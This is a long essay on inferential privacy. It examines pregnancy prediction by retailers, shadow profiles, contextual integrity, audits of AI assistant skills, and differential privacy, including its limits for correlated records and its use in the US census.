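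Now suppose the shop puts up a large sign, so that everyone knows it can tell from customers' shopping whether they are pregnant. On Thomson's view, this only makes the waiver more obvious. Rumbold and Wilson's answer depends on which of their formulations one uses. In some passages they protect information that a person was *unaware* others could infer, and Ana loses that protection when she reads the sign. In others they protect whatever she did not *intend* to make public. She would keep that protection, because she can foresee the inference without intending it, just as a driver foresees that she will wear out her tyres. The second formulation fits their argument better, since they think only an intentional act can waive a right.

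Marmor's example of the recorded phone calls supports the same answer. The sign makes the environment predictable again, because Ana now knows what her shopping will reveal. But if every shop has such a sign, she has to give up supplements or change how she buys everything just to keep one fact to herself for a few weeks. If only one shop has it, she can easily go elsewhere, so the shop has a much better case that she accepted the inference by staying.

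### When the data come from other people

Sharing nothing more with the shop about pregnancy or anything related to it would help Ana less than she might hope. To infer that she is pregnant, the shop needs some trace of her, such as a receipt, and a rule connecting such traces with pregnancy, which it can learn from other people. Target got its rule from the women on its baby-shower registry. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose determines what a company can infer about everybody else.

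They add that a person's refusal matters less the more representative the consenting group is. Suppose that 1,000 women join the registry and 400 of them buy unscented lotion, so the shop estimates that 40 percent of pregnant women do. If one of these women had refused to join, the estimate would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while its sampling error is about 1.5 points. Refusals would make the rule noticeably worse only if many women refused, or if those who refused were unlike those who joined.

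When most people share their data, even a refusal can reveal something about the person who refuses. Suppose the shop with 10,000 customers, 200 of whom are pregnant, offers a discount to anyone who will share her medical history. Nine in ten of the customers who aren't pregnant accept, and all the pregnant ones decline. Of the 1,180 women who decline, 200 are pregnant, so a woman who declines has a 17 percent chance of being pregnant, compared with 2 percent for customers in general.

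Sometimes the data about a person also comes from other people. When a member of a social network uploads her address book, the network's operator receives contact details for people who never joined. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann et al., 2012) showed that an operator can infer many of the relationships between non-members from which members are friends and which non-members they email. An operator could also build what *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) calls a "full shadow profile", a profile of someone who has no account.

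To test this, the researchers split a network's users into two groups and treated one as if they had never joined. They described each person using only the contact lists that members had shared. They then trained a model on the remaining members' sexual orientation and used it to predict the orientation of the supposed non-members.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, did a similar test with data that, as Scientific American reports, came from the defunct network Friendster. He retraced the network's growth and measured how well members' data predicted the relationship status and sexual orientation of people outside it. The predictions improved as the network grew and as members shared more contact lists, and each change strengthened the effect of the other. Mainz cites this study for the claim that Facebook has created shadow profiles, but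 the study doesn't show that. In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia says only that platforms could create them.

Mainz considers a woman who hides her politics and has no Facebook account. Facebook infers her politics from those of her friends, and he denies that this violates her right to privacy. People constantly make such inferences about each other's friends, and he thinks that counting them all as violations would require extreme revisions to our ordinary views of privacy. He adds that if Facebook does violate her right, the violation lies in how it obtained her details, which her friends handed over without asking her.

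Genes make this second answer less convincing. Suppose Annabel posts her genetic code, and her disorder requires only one faulty copy of a gene, which she inherited from a parent with one such copy. Each of her full siblings has a one in two chance of having inherited it, and an identical twin would almost certainly have it. If the disorder normally affects one person in 10,000, her brother's probability of having the faulty copy has risen from about 0.01 percent to 50 percent, although he has posted nothing. Brian can work this out without obtaining anything improperly, unless Annabel needed her brother's permission to post it, and requiring that permission would give him a veto over what she says about her own body.

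On Rumbold and Wilson's account, the brother cannot have waived a right through someone else's act. If Brian has reason to think the brother wants his genetic risk kept private, Brian infringes the brother's right by working it out. Mainz would have to say that the brother has no complaint about privacy, though he may have a different complaint if an insurer raises his premium.

Mühlhoff (2022) uses the term *predictive privacy* for what is at stake in such cases. Mühlhoff argues that applying a predictive model to someone to support a decision violates that person's privacy, even if no one steals data or identifies anyone in an anonymous dataset. On this view, the violation occurs whether or not the person's own data helped train the model.

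Mainz accepts that Facebook may act wrongly when it uses its inferences, for instance to manipulate voters, so his disagreement with Mühlhoff is partly about what to call the wrong. The label still matters, because if applying the model to someone is itself the violation, she can complain before a decision has harmed her. But Mühlhoff's definition seems too broad as it stands. A doctor who uses a risk calculator to decide whether to offer a patient a scan also applies a predictive model to an individual to support a decision, and few patients would object.

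### What individual control can still mean

Controlling what one shares offers little protection against inferences from other people's data. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* notes that inference can harm people who have disclosed nothing new, and gives the example of a stalker who doesn't know his victim's current address. Even if she is careful about everything she shares, other people may reveal enough for a system to help him find her.

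A control theorist has a good answer, but must give up the idea that people control their privacy mainly by deciding what to share. A pedestrian has control over when she crosses the road, even though she relies on drivers to stop at red lights. Marmor's account fits this answer because it requires a predictable environment, which no individual can create alone. Ana's right would then include a claim that the shop should not use her grocery purchases to infer her pregnancy, regardless of whose data it learned from.

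Placing the duty on the company that applies the rule would also prevent a conflict between Ana and the women on the registry. The women could tell Target their due dates, and Target would still not be allowed to score Ana. If Ana's control depended on their silence, she would need a veto over their announcements, and they would lose control over their own news.

Ana would also keep some choices. The shop could ask all its customers whether they would like offers for expectant mothers, and estimate the chance of pregnancy only for those who say yes. She would then be deciding whether the shop may infer a pregnancy, a choice she understands, without having to work out what each of hundreds of products reveals, which she can't do. Saying no would reveal little, because most women who aren't pregnant would also say no.

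But nobody could ask permission for every inference. A pharmacist who realises from two prescriptions that a customer may have a dangerous condition should probably say so, even though she never asked permission to make the inference. Marmor requires only a *reasonable* measure of control, but that word doesn't explain why the pharmacist may draw her conclusion and the shop may not. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that protecting privacy should never have depended on consent alone. They point out that in medical research, a review board considers whether a study's risks are worthwhile before anyone asks patients for consent. Whether a shop should be looking for pregnancies at all is a similar question, which Ana's consent to a store card doesn't settle.

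## Contextual integrity: judging an inference by its setting

According to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a shop should try to identify pregnant customers at all depends on what shops are for. Ana's consent is only one consideration, and it may not be enough, because the theory's standard is whether information flows appropriately.

### The procedure

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out four theses that amount to a procedure for judging a practice. The first step is to identify the context, a sphere of social life such as health care, education or commerce. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), a context consists of purposes, roles, types of information, norms and conditions of transmission. Nissenbaum regards the purposes as its essence. A context is not a place, so what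 happens in a hospital isn't automatically health care.

The evaluator then describes the flow with five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the *transmission principle*, meaning the condition under which it is passed on. "In confidence", "with consent", "for money" and "with a warrant" are transmission principles. The description has to identify people by role, because "doctor" implies training and duties that "person A" does not.

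Leaving out a parameter can hide a change. Defenders of street cameras argue that any passer-by could already see the people the cameras film. Nissenbaum answers that the transmission principle has changed, because people in a street can see who is looking at them but not who is watching through a camera.

The next step is to compare the flow of information with the established norm. Norms require some flows and forbid others. Voters, for example, expect officials not to know how they voted, but expect to know how their representatives voted.

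Under the theory, a flow that breaks a norm is suspect but not necessarily wrong. The last step is to judge whether the norm or the new practice is better by considering who gains and loses, the effect on values such as fairness and freedom, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the context. The appeal to purposes is the most distinctive part. If medical confidentiality protected only patients' interests, an employer could counter with its own interest in hiring healthy people. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of health care and endangers other people too. The same purpose can count against a patient's interest in confidentiality, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

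### A midwife and a shop

Suppose Ana goes to a clinic about nausea and tiredness, and the midwife who takes her history guesses that she is pregnant, though Ana hasn't mentioned it. The shop guesses the same thing from her purchases.

| | Midwife | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Health care | Commerce |
| Sender and subject | Ana, as a patient | Ana, as a customer |
| Recipient | A midwife at work | A retailer |
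| Information type | Symptoms | Purchases |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | In return for store-card discounts |
| Does this flow fit the norm? | Yes | Yes |
| Do people expect the recipient to work out a pregnancy from it? | Yes | No |

The midwife's guess raises no problem. People describe symptoms to a midwife so that she will interpret them, and a clinic cannot care for patients without drawing conclusions from what they say. On Rumbold and Wilson's account, she might need to justify her guess if she sensed that Ana wanted to keep the pregnancy to herself, but under contextual integrity she would not. Different norms would apply if she noticed Ana drinking water at the birthday dinner, because she would be there as a guest.

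The shop's guess is probably harder to justify. Shops customarily learn of a pregnancy when a customer mentions it, for instance by joining a baby-shower registry. If that is the norm, Target broke it, and the evaluator has to decide whether the new practice is better. Target gains sales and some women gain useful coupons, but others lose the chance to choose when to share their news, and the model mislabels some women who aren't pregnant. On fairness, Nissenbaum cites evidence that targeted advertising has discriminated by sex and race. On the purposes of commerce, she cites research suggesting that such advertising, and price discrimination in particular, makes consumers trust online shops less. Both findings concern advertising in general, so they are only weak evidence about pregnancy scores.

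### Is an inference a flow at all?

That verdict treats the shop's guess as a flow, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's definition. Nissenbaum uses "flow" for the passage of information from one party to another. *Privacy: An axiomatic approach* (2022), a mathematical treatment, is stricter and defines a flow as a directed transit between exactly two entities. When the shop scores Ana, only one entity is involved. Her purchases reached the shop earlier, in a flow that fitted the norm. The shop's computer then produced the score from them, so nobody sent the score to the shop. Read literally, contextual integrity gives no more grounds than Mainz's view does for objecting to what Target inferred from purchases it properly held.

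Some writers use "flow" more loosely. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of what public text reveals, describes inference as facts flowing out of the context in which people shared them. That description fits a retailer reading Ana's question about gentler routes, because the question has left the running group. It fits her shopping less well, since the record of her purchases stays with the shop.

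One could also apply contextual integrity only to the next flow of information after the inference, such as the shop posting coupons to Ana's home, where her family could see them, or selling its list to an insurer. But the complaint would then come late, and there would be no grounds for complaint against a shop that scored all its customers and kept the scores to itself. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that flows which respect the norms can still lead to inappropriate ones through clever inference.

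### Three possible repairs

The simplest repair is to treat an inference as a new type of information reaching the recipient. Nissenbaum does this with Facebook. If the norms let the company learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, she argues, learning it through analysis violates them.

It is less obvious which norms apply to the new information. Companies tend to assume that the rules for data also cover anything inferred from it, so a shop that may record lotion sales may also record a pregnancy it infers from them. Common sense suggests instead that records of lotion and vitamin purchases should get the same protection as a pregnancy. Applied generally, that would require till receipts to be as confidential as medical records.

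Nissenbaum accepts neither rule. She thinks how someone reaches a conclusion doesn't determine who may have it. She compares inference to making a bomb from fertiliser, which nobody would defend by pointing out that each ingredient is harmless. The danger of the product can justify limits on the ingredients, though each limit needs its own justification. In 2011, for example, the American government proposed requiring people who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register.

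This repair is incomplete because the theory requires a value for all five parameters, and the pregnancy score has no obvious sender. If Ana is the sender, she sent a message she never knew about, and if the shop is the sender, it is also the recipient.

A second repair keeps the definition of a flow and adds a limit on inference to the transmission principle. The shop would receive purchase data on the condition that it not infer customers' health from it. A shop that broke this condition would violate the terms of the original flow, much as a friend does when she repeats a secret.

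Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that regulators can work with all five parameters, not just the type of data. HIPAA, the American law on health records, already specifies who may receive which kinds of health information and what they may do with it. Researchers promise their subjects limits on how they will handle data, and police forces in liberal democracies must follow rules about how they gather information on suspects. By comparison, reclassifying one more kind of data from "public" to "private", as the United States did with Social Security numbers, is only a stopgap, because better inference will soon make it ineffective.

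A limit on what the recipient does later might be better described as a rule about use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and she has become more sympathetic to the idea. One reason is that a company can take over another and acquire data that the rules would have stopped it from receiving directly. It is also unclear who would set the condition. Ana and the shop never discussed one, and her photo of the birthday dinner was public with no condition attached.

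The most direct repair is to record whether the recipient received a fact or derived it. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a signal called *derivation* to the five parameters. (In 2019 Nissenbaum mentioned a similar project of her own, on the "origin" of information.) SkillPrivus is a tool that audits "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an AI assistant, by checking what a skill does with personal data against what its description promises and what is customary for that kind of data.

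Under this scheme, deriving an attribute is wrong only when it breaks the norms of its setting. A skill advertised as transcribing recordings breaks the norm if it also produces a mental-health label, but one advertised as providing an analysis may perform it. The midwife and the shop differ in the same way, because interpreting symptoms is part of a midwife's job, while diagnosing customers isn't part of selling lotion.

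The tool completed its analysis of 563 skills that handle personal data and flagged at least one potential violation in 307 of them. Derivation was the main cause in only 3.2 percent of the 2,144 operations it flagged, but this may understate how often inference was the problem, because the categories overlap. One skill promised to answer questions about a user's browsing history, and it also inferred the user's device type, though nothing left the user's computer. The tool recorded that the skill had derived a new attribute, but it classified the violation under information type. Here the original five parameters were enough, provided that an inferred fact counts as new information.

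The tool's verdicts are also uncertain. When three doctoral students judged 311 operations, its verdicts matched theirs 83.2 percent of the time, and the students agreed with one another 83.4 percent of the time. But almost all the operations were appropriate, so raters would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, agreement was 0.35 between the tool and the students and 0.48 among the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

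A developer also writes the description that helps set the norm, so a store card that promised "offers to suit your life" might seem to permit Pole's model. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues guard against such broad promises by requiring the most sensitive data to stay local unless the skill asks for consent, but that rule restricts where data may go rather than what a program may infer.

### Missing norms and bad ones

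All three repairs need norms about inference, and sometimes there are none. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that norms don't cover every flow, so it may be indeterminate whether a given flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum would then skip the comparison with custom and judge the flow directly by interests, values and purposes.

This makes a verdict possible, but the theory loses one of its advantages, because people can often agree about what is customary even when they disagree about values. They may also disagree about a setting's purpose. A marketer could say that commerce exists to bring people the goods they want, and that a pregnancy score serves that purpose very well. Nissenbaum admits that purposes are contentious even in health care, where people dispute whether prevention matters more than cure.

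Where norms do exist, they may be bad. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, object that the theory offers no way to recognise new violations that arise from established practices, and they quote Van de Poel's complaint about its "inherent conservatism". They argue, for example, that if posting videos of oneself online has become normal, it doesn't count as a violation under the theory, even though people can now use those videos to make fake pornography.

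Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms because they may represent a settled compromise between many interests. She grants that critics may find this naive, since powerful people benefit from many customs. But the presumption can be overcome, which is the purpose of the procedure's last step. In the videos example, making the fake would also be a new flow with a new recipient and a new use, so the theory could condemn it without condemning the original post.

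The reply works less well against gradual habituation. If every shop scored its customers for long enough, people would come to expect it, and the presumption might begin to favour the shops. To resist this shift, the theory has to distinguish what people expect from what they are entitled to expect. Engelmann and Nissenbaum allow for this distinction by saying that a norm may describe common behaviour, prescribe behaviour, or both.

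Gajavalli and colleagues prefer to define privacy as protection against harms from the use of personal data, whether someone disclosed the data or inferred it. They surveyed 400 students about 14 harms that might follow if AI inferred personal traits to predict who would drop out of a course or who would be the best candidate for a job. The students thought that using traits such as creativity and motivation would lead to biased and inconsistent decisions in education, but not in hiring. This is a difficulty for their alternative to contextual integrity, because it suggests that people judge the same inference differently in different settings.

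*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* warns that in court, a complicated and socially sensitive theory favours the side with more money and experience, which is usually the company. Nissenbaum sees the complexity as an advantage, since the theory's five parameters let lawmakers adjust a rule instead of choosing between letting information flow freely and banning the flow. Both could be right, because a company would have plenty to argue about under a general duty to respect context, but much less under a specific rule that shops may not estimate how likely customers are to be pregnant.

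### Data with no obvious meaning

The theory is harder to apply to what Nissenbaum calls *data primitives*, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a set of GPS coordinates or a reading from a phone's motion sensor. No custom governs who may receive a motion-sensor reading, because it means nothing to most people. Yet one project she describes used such phone data to predict whether someone had a disorder of impulsivity. A manufacturer of heating and lighting controls insisted that it could not design privacy into its product, which merely measured temperature, light and movement, but such measurements can reveal where in a building people are.

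Gajavalli and colleagues take her to mean that the theory excludes inferred information altogether. That reading is too strong, since she applies the theory to Target's pregnancy scores. The difficulty is with the raw trace. Once a system has turned it into a label such as "impulsive" or "pregnant", people know what the label means and can have norms about it.

Nissenbaum replies that other theories only postpone the problem. The control account, for instance, also runs into difficulty when people can't tell what their data reveal. This is fair, but it shows only that both theories have the problem. She offers principles rather than a solution. Under these principles, companies should let others inspect how they infer "home" from GPS traces, and should have to show that the results do no harm. She argues that companies are better placed than their customers to know what the data can reveal,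 because their business is to find this out.

An app may respect a user's refusal to share GPS coordinates and still infer by other means that she is in a hospital. Nissenbaum reports that people have a clearer sense of what is appropriate when asked about meaningful places than about coordinates. A rule against inferring hospital visits would therefore be easier to understand and harder to evade than a rule about coordinates.

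### How researchers apply it to language models

Contextual integrity has become popular among researchers studying privacy in language models, but they seldom use the whole framework. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviewed nine works that apply it. Seven described information flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others measured things like leaks of sensitive data or breaches of the law. None examined whether the norms themselves were legitimate.

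None of the nine worked from actual social norms, either. They used substitutes such as statutes, survey answers or instructions to share only what a task requires. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Surveys can mislead in the other direction, because patients may dislike a rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu acknowledge that the nine works remain useful for testing whether a model obeys a law or matches public opinion, but the works don't show that it respects privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. By its creators' own account, SkillPrivus also approximates norms instead of establishing them from social practice.

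What counts as a failure in these tests matters even more for inference. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (November 2026) specifies all five parameters and varies whether the person asking is entitled to the information. Its main experiments concern Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and home addresses, and a model scores well if it shares or withholds them appropriately. A model could get a perfect score on this kind of test by refusing to tell Ana's manager that she is pregnant, even if it had inferred the pregnancy from her questions about running.

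## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

Verdicts under contextual integrity depend on norms, which people dispute. Statisticians and computer scientists have instead looked for a guarantee they can prove. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. If a hospital's tables met this standard, nobody could use them to guess even slightly better whether Ana is pregnant.

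### Why Dalenius's goal is out of reach

Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet the goal. In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An observer knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little from this alone, but once he looks up the average, he knows her height. Gross need not be in the database, so she couldn't have protected herself by staying out of it.

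The general proof applies this trick to any useful database. A database is useful only if it gives answers that people couldn't predict, and unpredictable answers can serve as an encryption key. Somebody who knows both Ana's secret and the coming answers could encrypt the secret with those answers and give the result to an observer, who could read it once the database published them. Random errors in the answers don't prevent this, because the observer can recover the same key from answers that are only roughly right. The key can't be kept from snoops, as it would be in ordinary cryptography, because they read the same public tables as researchers.

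In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor identify the observer's side information as the main obstacle. In *Inferential or Differential*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) doubt that their result matters much in practice, since such side information may reveal the secret by itself. Someone who hears that a man takes ten times as many HIV tests as the average person has learned something sensitive without looking up the average.

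The objection works for HIV tests, but an observer rarely needs such odd side information. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, points out that the observer could assume that Gross's height depends on her age, sex and ethnicity in the same way as other people's. The observer could then learn that relationship from a survey. Target made the same sort of assumption when it applied a pattern from its baby-shower registry to other shoppers.

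### What epsilon means

Dwork's response was to change the goal. A hospital can't guarantee that its statistics will never expose Ana, but it can guarantee that including her record will make very little difference. Let K be a procedure that takes a database, uses some randomness and produces a result for publication. K is *ε-differentially private* if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. In words, whatever the hospital might publish is almost as likely without Ana's record as with it. The number ε (epsilon) determines how much "almost" allows. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so her record can make a result at most 11 percent more likely.

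The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients are pregnant. It draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the distribution's scale is set to 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. That hardly matters to a health planner if 3,000 patients are pregnant, but it is ten times what Ana's record could add to the count. Even an observer who knew every other patient's record and put the chance that Ana is pregnant at 2 percent could raise that estimate only to 2.2 percent.

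The method's guarantees add up, which is an important strength. If the hospital publishes ten results at an ε of 0.1 each, the total ε is at most 1. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) show in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* that older methods can fail after only two releases. In their example, two hospitals each publish patients' exact conditions but only approximate ages and postcodes, so that each patient matches several others on those details. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives and that she visited both hospitals. She could be any of four patients in one table and any of six in the other, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so her employer can deduce that she has it.

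Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the results of an analysis, whatever else an observer knows. This is consistent with Dwork's impossibility result because, as Dwork acknowledges, "a bad disclosure can still occur". Side information can still expose Alice, but it would have exposed her almost as easily if the hospitals had left her record out.

The mathematics doesn't determine what ε should be. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds noise, which makes statistics less accurate, and Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, argue that society has to weigh privacy against accuracy. The label "differential privacy" is also not very informative by itself, since Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) count more than 200 formulations.

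### With and without, before and after

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography, including Dwork, give a simple example of what the guarantee leaves out. They imagine a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude that his risk is high. Suppose a new study persuades an insurer to raise its estimate of a smoker's chance of lung cancer from 1 percent to 15 percent. The odds it assigns to Mr. S getting the disease rise about seventeenfold. But he never took part in the study, so the increase did not depend on whether his record was included.

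Differential privacy compares a world that includes a person's record with one that leaves it out. Mr. S may care more about what the insurer believed before the study and what it believes now. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, define *inferential privacy* to measure that change. A procedure has ν-inferential privacy (ν is the Greek letter nu) if, for every result it might produce,

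odds after the result ≤ e^ν × odds before the result

The result multiplies the odds that Ana is pregnant by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if she is pregnant divided by its probability if she isn't.

If the other patients' records are independent of Ana's, the rest of the database has the same probability distribution in both cases. Only her record differs, so the factor is at most e^ε, and the two kinds of privacy coincide. But if the records are correlated, a change in Ana's record goes along with changes in other people's, and all of these affect the result.

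Ghosh and Kleinberg illustrate this with identical twins, whose records match because either both carry a gene or neither does. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, so changing both takes two steps, each of which can multiply an observer's odds that the twins carry the gene by up to e^ε. With *n* identical records, the factor can reach e^(nε). The table shows how far an observer could move from an even guess about Ana if some of her relatives had records identical to hers.

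| Identical records, including Ana's | Largest change in the odds at ε = 0.1 | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 30 | 20.1 | 95% |

Real relatives aren't so alike, and weak correlations do much less damage. Ghosh and Kleinberg measure how strongly everyone else's data, taken together, bears on any one person's. If this total influence is at most 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. With a total influence of one half and an ε of 0.1, the odds can change by at most a factor of about 1.5. As the total influence approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, and a slight increase in correlation can sometimes cause a very large loss of inferential privacy. When records are positively correlated in a fairly strong sense, even a well-designed procedure like the hospital's, which added Laplace noise to a simple total, produces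 the worst case.

Dwork had noticed that the guarantee weakens for groups, and she thought it should, because the aim is to publish information about large groups.

The smoking study is also a case of correlated records. To an insurer that doesn't yet know how dangerous smoking is, every other smoker's medical history is evidence about Mr. S, which is also why the study is useful to his doctor. With thousands of smokers in the study, nε is so large that it hardly limits what the insurer can learn.

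### Predicting attributes from protected data

Wang and colleagues work out how noise affects an inference about one patient. A hospital's database contains 100 women from a certain postcode, 99 of whom have HIV. An observer who knows that Alice is one of the 100 asks for both counts, each with noise added at an ε of 0.1, and divides one by the other to estimate the chance that she has HIV. On average, his answer is 2 percent too high. Wang and colleagues make this sound more alarming than it is, because by their own formula a single answer would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. But with 1,000 women and the same share of infections, the typical error falls to 2 points, because noise that hides one person's contribution matters less as the group grows.

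Cormode tested whether whole populations are predictable in this way. He took a survey of about 30,000 adults and computed simple counts, such as how many married people had each level of education. He added noise to the counts and used them to build a model that predicted people's marital status or occupation from their other answers. The model's confidence exceeded 80 percent for roughly a quarter of the people when predicting marital status, but for only 1 percent when predicting occupation. These confident predictions were correct up to 85 percent of the time. Accuracy fell only gradually as he added more noise, and the model still did better than chance at an ε of 0.01.

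He also left some people's records out of the counts and found that the model predicted their occupations about as well as those of the people included, whom they resembled. Marital status and occupation are not very sensitive, but the same calculation would work for any surveyed attribute that correlates with visible facts.

The largest test used the American census. The US Census Bureau added differentially private noise to data from the 2020 count (*Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). Before the bureau published those data, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined trial versions made from the 2010 census (*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, 2021). They predicted the race of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file includes many voters' self-reported race. Their method combines how common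 a voter's name is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the voter's census block, the smallest area for which the bureau publishes figures.

The first and last rows of this table come from a follow-up, *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2022).

| Neighbourhood data | Wrong, using surname only | Wrong, using full name |
|---|---|---|
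| None | 40.9% | 19.0% |
| 2010 census as published | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| With noise, ε = 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.3% |
| With noise, ε = 12.2 | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| With noise, ε = 19.61 (the final setting) | 15.5% | 10.2% |

When the method otherwise had only a surname, knowing the voter's neighbourhood cut its errors by more than half, and the noise made almost no difference. But this is a poor test of strict differential privacy, because an ε of 19.61 allows the odds to change by a factor of 328 million, and even 4.5 allows a factor of 90. An ε of 0.1 would probably have ruined the predictions, but also the figures for everyone else who uses them, because a typical error of 10 or more can swamp the figures for a block with a few dozen residents. Cormode's results are better evidence that a strict guarantee and accurate predictions can coexist, provided the groups are large.

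### Does a general truth violate anyone's privacy?

Kenny and colleagues concluded from their first study that differential privacy may not prevent accurate prediction of sensitive attributes, which prompted the experts' statement about Mr. S. Bun and colleagues reply that the method worked as it should, because it let researchers learn how names and neighbourhoods relate to race without exposing any individual's census answers. They point out that the prediction for a voter changes if she moves or changes her name, so in their view it describes a statistical relationship and isn't about her. They argue that anyone who calls it a breach of privacy would have to "define science to be a privacy attack".

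In their follow-up, Kenny and colleagues concede that the predictions don't violate differential privacy, but they deny that this settles whether the predictions violate privacy. They prefer to consider *absolute disclosure risk*, the probability that an observer can work out a person's attribute from the published data and whatever else the observer knows. They also quote a report that the bureau commissioned from JASON, a group of scientific advisers. The advisers argue that revealing a person's presence in the census does no harm, since everyone is supposed to be in it, and that the bureau should worry about what people can infer. This argument understates the protection that differential privacy offers, which hides the content of a person's record as well as its presence. But a voter gains little from that protection if an observer can already infer the attribute from her name and address.

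Cormode makes the critics' case from the observer's point of view. An observer who is confident that he knows a person's secret doesn't care whether she took part in the study that let him infer it. He couldn't have inferred it without that study, because he would never spend millions on genetic research to learn about one neighbour. Once the results are published, he can build a model from them for free.

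Early proponents of differential privacy, whom Wang and colleagues quote, answered that if others can learn a fact about someone from other people's records, the fact was never truly under her control, and hiding in "a high mountaintop cave" wouldn't help her. Wang and colleagues reply that the publisher does have control, because it decides what to release.

Publishing a general truth is different from applying it to a person. Bun and colleagues write that the inference about cancer risk took place before Mr. S was born, but by then researchers had established only a fact about smokers. Nobody could draw a conclusion about Mr. S until they learned that he smoked. The argument therefore defends the researchers, but not an insurer that looks for smokers in order to charge them more. Whether the insurer wrongs him depends on what he is owed when the evidence comes from other people, which cannot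 be settled by choosing a value of ε.

By the critics' standard, a publication violates privacy whenever it improves somebody's guess about a person. Under Dwork's proof, that standard rules out every useful statistic, including the link between smoking and cancer. A workable standard must instead limit how much a guess can improve. Wang and colleagues suggest a separate limit for each condition, so that an observer could become fairly sure that Alice has flu but never that she has HIV. They meet these limits by sorting patients into small groups and publishing each group's exact conditions. The two hospitals published their data in much the same way, and an observer who compared their tables could still identify Alice's condition.

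A model that relies on surnames and neighbourhoods will usually misjudge the race of a Black voter who has a typically white surname and lives on an almost entirely white block. Her census answer would reveal what the model usually gets wrong, and differential privacy is designed to protect such answers. Published tables can expose what people told the census. In an experiment that Kenny and colleagues describe, the bureau combined its published 2010 tables with commercial databases and revealed the race of 17 percent of respondents. Differential privacy helps people who depart from the pattern more than those who fit it.

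Accurate statistics can also endanger everyone in a group. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the Army figures for small areas to help it intern Japanese Americans. (It also gave the Secret Service individual records from Washington.) Noise that hid any one resident would probably have left the small-area figures almost as useful to the Army. People who feared internment would have had good reason to want those figures withheld, even if the wrong lay in the internment and not in the statistics.

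The American government has now abandoned differential privacy for its census, though not because of these objections. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau from using noise in any statistical product, according to the text reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The bureau is to publish coarser figures instead, and to withhold figures as a last resort. In MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data.

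Coarser figures may make it harder to predict a voter's race, because the prediction relies on detail about small areas. But mapmakers need the same detail to draw voting districts. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist and co-author of the economic analysis, expects the bureau will have to completely redesign its 2030 data for mapmakers. Coarsening alone also has no equivalent of ε to limit what someone can learn about a record by combining several tables.

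### Clues that arrive after training

A developer can also train an AI model with differential privacy, so that removing any one person's text would barely change the probability of getting any particular model. This makes the model less likely to memorise details such as a phone number that appears once in the training data. It doesn't stop the model from learning that hook turns are a speciality of Melbourne, because many people have written about them and no single person's text matters much.

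The guarantee limits what the model reveals about the people whose text trained it. Ana's question about gentler running routes reaches the model after training, when she or somebody else types it in, so the guarantee doesn't cover her, just as it didn't cover the people Cormode held back from the training data.

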